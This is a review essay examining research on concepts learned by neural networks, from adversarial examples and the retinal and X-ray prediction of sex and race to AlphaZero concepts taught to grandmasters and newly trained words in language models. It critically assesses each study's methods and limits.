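Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. "Exponentially" refers to how volume grows with dimension. Doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by 4, doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 8, and in d dimensions the factor is 2^d. That is about a million in 20 dimensions and about 10^921 in 3,060. If the "cat" manifold fills nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it, and a tiny change to the photograph will make the network classify it as a cat.

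Their measurements fit this account. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that withstood attacks better had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise had to change more to reach them. Most images sampled from the manifolds looked like noise, even for robust networks. But in one of the most robust networks, samples from the three categories with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

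The size of the gap is much less certain than the table suggests, because the two columns measure different kinds of things. Natural photographs of cats are only some of the images that people would call cats. People still see a cat when faint noise is added to a photograph of one, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. The full set of images that people accept as cats therefore has far more than 10 dimensions.

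The sampling method also raises the network's participation ratio. It starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a slight change is enough to make the network classify the noise as a cat, the samples will still vary in nearly every direction, and the ratio will be close to its maximum. For the same reason, the method itself partly creates a link between high dimension and a short distance from the starting noise.

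High dimension doesn't guarantee a large volume. In three dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.9 fills 73% of a cube with sides of 1, but in 3,060 dimensions the fraction is about 10^−140. A network's manifold could extend in almost every direction and still fill almost none of the space.

The confident answers to noise are real, though, and so is the improvement in robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't fully explain adversarial perturbations, because robust networks compress the entire manifold rather than only ignoring particular features. This argument relies on the doubtful dimension estimates, and even if those are right, the two explanations are compatible. A network could learn faint predictive patterns from photographs and then confidently label any noise that contains them.

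### Robust networks still disagree with people

If adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable and manifolds smaller, it might also make networks classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images on which two robust networks disagree. A program adjusted the input to an image generator until, for example, one network confidently classified the picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures in total.

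On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The majority vote of other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design forces the networks' scores to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches each choice. The scores therefore show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

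A fairer test involved 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, their judgments matched people's 67.3% of the time, a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between people. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

A network's average match with human behaviour is also a weak predictor of how well it withstands attacks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks on 105 tests, many of them comparisons with human behaviour or brain activity. The average match with human behaviour explained at most 6% of the variation in robustness to attacks. Some individual tests predicted robustness better, especially those that measure how a network responds to texture or whether it relies on shape.

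## Medical images: patient sex and race detected where doctors see no sign

In two medical studies, networks predicted things about patients that specialists couldn't see in the images. In one, they predicted sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and in the other, they predicted race from X-rays and other scans. Specialists couldn't check these predictions by looking at the images, as anyone can when a network labels a photograph of a dog or a cat, but the patients' records showed that the predictions were usually right.

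### Sex in photographs of the retina

The retinal result came from Google research on heart disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on about 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, a US service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The networks learned to predict age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and several other facts about patients.

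The networks predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 on new patients from both sources. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The networks also predicted age to within 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean, but they did little better than the mean at predicting body mass index.

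Eye doctors knew of no sign that would let them tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's. The ophthalmologists correctly picked the man's eye 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. An AUC measures how often a network would get this same choice right, so the matching figure for Poplin's networks is 97%, though on different photographs.

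Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that mattered to each prediction. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the researchers made the maps with smaller networks that they had trained separately, and the maps don't show what the networks detected in those areas.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, mention some ophthalmologists' suggestion that the network might be picking up traces of mascara, along with several more serious explanations. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They tested whether the network detects a patchwork in women's retinas, which might arise because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no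 patchwork, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it can't be relying on the patchwork.

A network can also detect a patient's sex in photographs from a different clinic, though less accurately. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* had an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time, with 85.4% accuracy on healthy eyes and 69.4% on eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

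### Teaching people the cues

Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and recorded how much the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs they examined. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that certain blood vessels leave the disc at different angles in men and women. Yamashita and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by measuring eyes directly, and had combined vessel angles with the shape of the disc and the colour around it to predict sex with an AUC of 0.78.

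Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online to see whether people could use the vessel angles. It included a tutorial, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54% on the test, and the best scored around 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

Delavari and colleagues were more systematic:

1. They trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes.
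2. They studied heatmaps of what the network relied on, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to it, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and 9 showed a significant difference.
4. They measured those 9 again in another 400 photographs, and 5 held up.

In men, the visible blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The ring around the optic disc was also darker. The researchers then gave people about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on these differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The table shows how often people picked the man's eye from a pair:

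| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs | 52.0% | 66.2% |

This looks much better than the quiz result, but part of the difference comes from the task. The quiz used single photographs, and by the usual formula, someone who is right on 66% of pairs would be right on about 61% of single photographs.

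What people learned is less clear. The most reliable of the five differences was the number of branching points, which averaged 349 in men and 333 in women. Individuals vary by about 55 either way, so a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. Combining all five differences perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, but they overlap, since a vessel with more branches has more branching points. People who scored 66% may therefore have picked up something extra from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been clearer than average. No group practised without the presentation, so the study can't show how much each part of the training contributed.

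Delavari and colleagues suggest that people learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network, because people and the network performed about equally well. But the network was weak, with an AUC of 0.73 at best. They attribute this to the small number of training photographs, and Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, got a similar result with even fewer. People have learned to recognise part of the difference between men's and women's retinas, but most of what the best networks use is still unexplained. Dieck and colleagues wrote that the remaining features might be "even unconceivable to us". I doubt this is true of all of them, since two groups found usable cues within a few years of Poplin's paper.

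Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after training. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which takes professionals years to master. Beginners quickly performed as well as the professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, so finding the cue may be much harder than learning to use it.

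The group has since looked for sex differences in diabetic retinopathy. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from retinal images of patients with the disease, with men and women matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. The better network had an AUC of 0.75. Its heatmaps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. This might mean that the disease takes a different course in each sex, but the specific features the network used are unknown and nobody has tested the idea on patients.

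### Race in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

A correct prediction of race matches what the patient reported, but doesn't show that race is a biological category. The network could be detecting something about patients' bodies, living conditions or earlier medical care, or how the hospital took the image. Race is still real in the sense that people classify themselves and one another by it, and this affects how others treat them, including in hospital.

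The main data were chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private set from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, about 0.9 for neck and hand X-rays, and 0.81 for mammograms.

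Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether known differences between the groups could explain this, by predicting race from those differences alone:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms gave 0.81) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicts nearly as well as the images do. Networks also did about as well on patients with no disease as on everyone else, and the AUC was still at least 0.94 after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density. However, a network trained on patients with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced set may have been too small to learn from.

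Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect on prediction. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, and prediction got much worse only once the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter removes broad areas of light and dark, leaving only fine texture. Networks trained on such images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels prediction was better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole.

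These tests found no single spot or type of detail that a radiologist could learn to look for. The signal may consist of many weak cues spread across the image.

Gichoya and colleagues relied on the general belief among radiologists that nobody can see race in a scan, and didn't test any radiologists. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. On 480 X-rays, the radiologists identified race only marginally better than chance. They had no training or practice at this task, so their results are comparable to the ophthalmologists' 51.6%, not the 65.9%.

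### How the image was taken

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks don't rely on how particular hospitals take images, because they could still predict race at other hospitals and on images from a single machine or site. But if many hospitals share a habit, such as X-raying some groups more often in bed than standing up, a network that relies on the traces this leaves in the images will work at all of them.

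Later work suggests that such habits matter. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that how the X-ray is taken affects the prediction of race, and that correcting for this makes diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a classifier can predict race using only a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. Such a count does not show anatomy, but it could reflect the patient's tissues as well as the machine's settings.

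The direction of the X-ray beam is one measurable cue. In the data used by *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam entered from the front in 75.9% of images of White patients and 68.9% of images of Black patients. A classifier using only this difference would have an AUC of about 0.535. If differences in how the images were taken explain much of the networks' success, the networks must be combining many such cues.

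*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. It compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian and described in words how the two sets differed. But the sets could differ in ways the classifier never used, so this is weaker evidence than removing a cue and seeing whether accuracy falls. Nobody has yet shown how much of the original result would remain if hospitals took every image the same way.

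### Whether diagnosis depends on it

A model that can predict a patient's race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use this ability in ways that affect patients, but their experiments didn't test this. They drew on earlier findings that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls these misses underdiagnosis, because the model wrongly declares a sick patient healthy and the patient may go untreated.

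Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many networks to diagnose disease, froze their representations, and measured how well a classifier could predict race, sex or age from them. Networks whose representations allowed better predictions generally had larger gaps in error rates between patient groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.82 for age in deciding whether an X-ray was normal. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points.

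Special training could close most of these gaps without much loss of accuracy, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks that were fairer on data like their training data were less fair elsewhere. The networks whose representations revealed least about patients were often the fairest at new hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts* similarly reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and diagnosis fairer.

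The 2025 study by Yang, Liu and colleagues compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists did, but its rate of missed diagnoses varied more between groups. The comparison used only 666 X-rays from a collection in which about 5% of patients are Black, so its figures for race are based on few Black patients. On the much larger Boston collection, the model also wrongly classified female, younger and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients, and this error was even more common for Black women.

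These correlations leave open why a model's accuracy depends on information about the patient. Glaucoma, for example, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, devised a test to separate the two explanations. A model might call older-looking eyes diseased because most of the diseased eyes in its data are old, which is a shortcut. Or the signs of the disease might resemble the signs of age. The test works like this:

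1. Find the direction in the representation that best separates older from younger patients, and another that separates men from women.
2. Erase both, retrain a simple disease classifier on what is left, and measure the drop in AUC.
3. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither sex nor age predicts the disease, and repeat the test on these pairs.
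4. Subtract the drop that comes from erasing directions built from randomly shuffled ages and sexes.

Erasing a direction d of length 1 from a list of numbers x means computing

$$\tilde{x} = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Everything along the first axis has gone.

Sharma tested six models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing information about age and sex lowered the AUC in every case, by as much as 0.09. With matched pairs, the extra drop was never more than 0.005, the smallest drop the test can reliably detect. The models had been using age and sex as shortcuts. But for the dataset with the largest drop, Sharma had only 79 pairs and could match them only on age. The test also didn't cover race, where the evidence is still mostly correlational.

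Sharma also found that further training a model on that same dataset left its accuracy unchanged but nearly doubled how strongly its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes. Anyone overseeing the model by its accuracy alone would have missed the change.

### What an overseer would know without the label

Researchers could find and check these groupings because hospitals had recorded each patient's sex and race. Poplin's and Gichoya's teams each chose a familiar category and trained networks to predict it, so the networks learned new cues to an existing category rather than forming a new one.

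CheXzero is closer to the situation Olah worried about, because nobody trained it to predict race. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify Black patients from CheXzero's representation with an AUC of 0.78, but they needed race labels to fit the classifier. Without those labels, the information would have been just as available to the model, but nobody would have known to look for it.

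Suppose an overseer has a glaucoma model and its retinal photographs, but no record of the patients' sex. The model diagnoses well, and its heatmaps highlight the optic disc. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, and networks also find much of the evidence for sex there. The heatmaps would therefore look much the same, and reassure an eye doctor, whether the model was detecting the disease, the patient's sex or both.

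The overseer could instead sort the photographs into groups using the model's representation and ask experts what the images in each group have in common. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* did this with another kind of retinal scan. Two teams of specialists looked at ten images from each group and named up to three shared features in clinical terms. This works well for features that specialists can see. If a group consisted of men's eyes, specialists who can't tell men's eyes from women's would probably report no shared feature or name an incidental one. The overseer might then dismiss the group as noise.

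If the patients' records included sex, comparing each group with everything in them would immediately show that the groups differ by sex. Otherwise, even serious harm could be hard to notice. If a model misses disease in 10% of one group and 30% of another, and the groups are equally large, the overseer sees only that it misses 20% overall, and the missed cases would look like ordinary errors.

Records often lack the relevant column. Of the five chest X-ray collections that Yang, Liu and colleagues used, three have no information on race. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few. These categories are well known, whereas a property that nobody has named wouldn't be in any hospital's records. An overseer would first have to suspect that it existed and then find a way to measure it.

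## Chess: extracting AlphaZero's concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Because it never saw a human game, it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. Many of its concepts are familiar, however. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's representations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for the unfamiliar ones. Unlike the medical researchers, they had no labels such as sex or race to guide the search.

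AlphaZero's network converts a position into a representation, which it uses to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best. Schut and colleagues set aside whatever AlphaZero gains by searching further. They looked for superhuman knowledge, in which they included both new combinations of familiar ideas and ideas that nobody has had.

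### A concept as a direction

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's representation, given by a list of numbers, v, with as many entries as the list representing a position. To score how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiplied the matching entries of the two lists and added the products, as with similarities between pictures.

To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with one that it rejected. If the chosen line was better because of some concept, that concept should score higher in it at every step. With z⁺ for the representations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, a program looks for the v that minimises

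$$\sum_k |v_k| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, so that the concept depends on as few numbers as possible. The problem is convex, so a program can reliably find the best solution instead of getting stuck on one that is only better than nearby ones.

Suppose that a line has two steps and each representation has two numbers. The chosen line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The formula as written would accept a v made only of zeros, so this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at each step. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which makes the chosen line score 1 higher at the first step and 1.5 higher at the second, without using the second number in each representation.

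For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, to narrow the possible solutions.

Even so, each search used at most a few dozen conditions to determine a direction, which is a list of up to 16,384 numbers. Many directions would satisfy those conditions, and the one the program finds may describe only a single position. The researchers therefore needed a way to discard directions that didn't generalise.

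### The two filters

The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn from examples:

1. Search AlphaZero's games for other positions in which the direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These are the concept's prototypes.
2. As the student, take the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
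3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities.
4. Test it on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students learned a concept faster when they trained on its prototypes than when they trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

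This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so some candidates may have failed because every recent version of AlphaZero had already learned them, rather than because they were impossible to teach.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. For each collection they worked out a set of basic directions, u, from which its representations could be rebuilt. They then checked how well each set could rebuild the concept:

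$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}} \Big\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if the basic directions from the human games approximate v less accurately than those from AlphaZero's games. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), and let each collection have one basic direction, (1, 0) for the human games and (0.8, 0.6) for AlphaZero's. The closest approximation using the human direction is (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves a squared error of about 0.08, so the concept scores about 0.56. Schut and colleagues kept a concept if its score was positive for every number of basic directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

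"Novel" is a weaker label here than it might seem. Any positive score was enough to pass the filter. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in about 5% more dimensions than human games (8,269 versus 7,857). The filter also measures what happens in grandmasters' games rather than what grandmasters know, and they might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four world champions

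To test whether people could learn the surviving concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters who had each won some kind of world title. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) named them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but didn't say who got which score.

Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first had two hours to find the best move in each position. They then spent an hour studying the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no explanation in words. Finally, they had two hours for new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which positions shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave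 the wrong reasons for it.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the evidence for improvement overwhelming, but the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for eight gains and two losses with this average. If we count only the direction of each change, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but much less certain than the published error implies.

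### A bishop that moves twice

In one of the first puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5 instead, which invites Black to chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, giving the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

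That pawn matters a few moves later. In one line from AlphaZero's search, the players exchange knights, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black attacks the queen. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White then goes on developing pieces and stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn still on h7.

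Players have long provoked weak pawn moves, and they also sacrifice queens, though usually for an immediate gain. This plan is unusual because it combines the two for a slow, long-term advantage. It is therefore better described as a new combination of known properties than as a property that people can't perceive.

After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Another puzzle for the same concept involved advancing a pawn in front of White's king, which the player described as "not natural". The player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept, roughly as using tactical threats to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common.

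### Where AlphaZero and the players disagreed

Chess players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. One player failed to learn a concept that went against these habits because it involved gaining space while behind in material and leaving the king less protected. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because Black could keep the extra material. After training, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that they fell back on strategies they knew better.

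Some disagreements had nothing to do with concepts. In a drawn endgame, AlphaZero played a move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that any sensible player would keep the game going, since Black was running no risk and White might make a mistake. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it picks moves suited to an opponent of equal strength and doesn't try to set problems for a weaker one. The grandmaster's advice is better for beating people, but scoring based on AlphaZero's choices would mark it wrong.

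In other positions the correct move looked dangerous and was safe only because of a tactical detail several moves later. Finding that detail may take more calculation than a person can manage, even one who understands the idea behind the move.

### Limits of the study

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A control group of equally strong players could have spent the same hour studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. If they had improved as much, the concepts would explain little of the improvement. The retinal training study has a similar gap, but it had 57 participants, whereas chess has very few players of world-championship strength.

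The study also cannot measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn, because the first filter discards whatever the student network fails to learn. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it might learn things that no person could, or fail to learn things that a person would pick up easily. And the search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction. Players didn't improve on 5 of the 13 concepts, but four examples and an hour of study are far too little to show that those five are unlearnable.

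In the study, people partly learned to recognise a superhuman system's groupings. As in Go, game results make these groupings easier to check than most.

### Human concepts in a network's deeper layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reached a more worrying conclusion about a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without any search. The researchers tried to predict from the network's representation whether a position contained each of six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on well-protected advanced squares. Their predictions were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give about 50%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

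The results show that human concepts become harder to decode in later layers, but this doesn't establish that the network has formed new concepts. The early layers are close to the raw description of the board, so a simple formula can detect a pawn in the centre almost directly. The final layers only have to produce a move. A network could discard information it has finished using, or store it in a form that a simple formula can't read, without forming any new concept.

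The choice of formulas makes this more likely. The network keeps a separate list of 1,024 numbers for each of 79 symbols that describe the position and the move. The two more accurate methods, both linear, used only the list for the move, so they will miss any information about the pawns that is held elsewhere in deep layers. A third method, a small neural network, used all 79 lists, including the one for the move, but scored only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess positions, compared with 71% to 86% for the linear methods. The low scores must therefore partly reflect the methods. Training data was also limited, since the ordinary positions include only about 100 examples of each concept.

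AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. Schut and colleagues tested their method on human concepts from the same collection of puzzles, and the directions they found in AlphaZero's late layers still separated chosen from rejected lines 90% to 92% of the time on new examples. Strengthening a concept's direction also made AlphaZero better at the matching puzzles, so the network was evidently using that direction. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but this one shows that a very strong chess network can still represent human concepts in its late layers.

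Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. Formulas fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate there, with accuracy for the knight concept, for example, falling from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network memorises familiar patterns instead of understanding principles, though the fitted formulas, rather than the network, may depend on familiar patterns.

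Testing Olah's prediction would require comparing weak and strong chess networks, because a deeper layer is not a more capable model. To show that a network has an alien concept, researchers would need to find a direction that changes which moves the network plays and that strong players can't learn to recognise.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had words for what AlphaZero was doing. Been Kim, who worked on that study, has since written a paper with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos arguing that people should invent such words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they warn that a familiar label encourages people to assume that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. For instance, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron".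 A new word would have reminded people that what the unit tracks probably differs from what they mean by sentiment.

One objection is that a long description in ordinary words would do just as well as a new word. They reply that people couldn't talk easily about houses if they had to describe one every time, and that words can be combined, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words can't express a machine's concepts.

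Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers train only the new word's list, so that requests containing the word lead to the kind of answer they want. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a request doesn't contain the word.

They tried this on Gemma, an open model from Google. When they asked for an answer of 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma's answers to their test questions were never the required length. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, the answers often were. They trained another word to make answers more varied. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answers 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it has only about a 20% chance of naming a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With the new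 word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied and its chance of naming the number rose sharply.

Both of these words are for teaching a human concept to a machine. A third was meant to teach people a machine's concept, in this case what Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma rated its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Answers meant to be extremely "good" in this sense then averaged 3.8, and those meant to be extremely "not good" averaged 3.2. The word had some effect, but people still had to read the answers to work out what it meant.

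Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model to explain its new words. They had trained one word on single-sentence answers, and when they asked a newer version of Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the suggestion had looked like a mistake. The same request shortened Gemini's answers. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

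They turned this into a general test, which they call plug-in evaluation. It replaces the new word with the model's own description and measures how much of the effect remains:

$$\frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" gets (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. For longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word and had Gemini condense the replies into an instruction. Some of the results were:

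| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions usually worked well, but the one for "like" mostly failed. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, says nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

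### Testing whether a description is true

A description can pass the plug-in test without being accurate. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, but its instruction is to reply with a random word, a string of characters or an incomplete sentence. Such replies are wrong, though probably not in the way the training examples were. "Lack" produces the right behaviour, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it.

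People also chose all seven concepts, so they already knew what each description should include. The closest thing to a machine's own concept in this work was a word for answers that Gemini would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when given a few examples instead. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test a description of that word, which would have been the most interesting case.

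A better test is whether the description lets someone predict new cases, including near misses. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) built such a test for explanations of chess moves. A language model is given positions that follow from a good move and from a weaker one, and must write a short program that returns true or false for a feature that separates them. They then try the program on three new sets of eight positions each, made up of good positions, bad positions, and near misses that begin along the good line but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two sets perfectly, but it scores zero if it is also true of every near miss.

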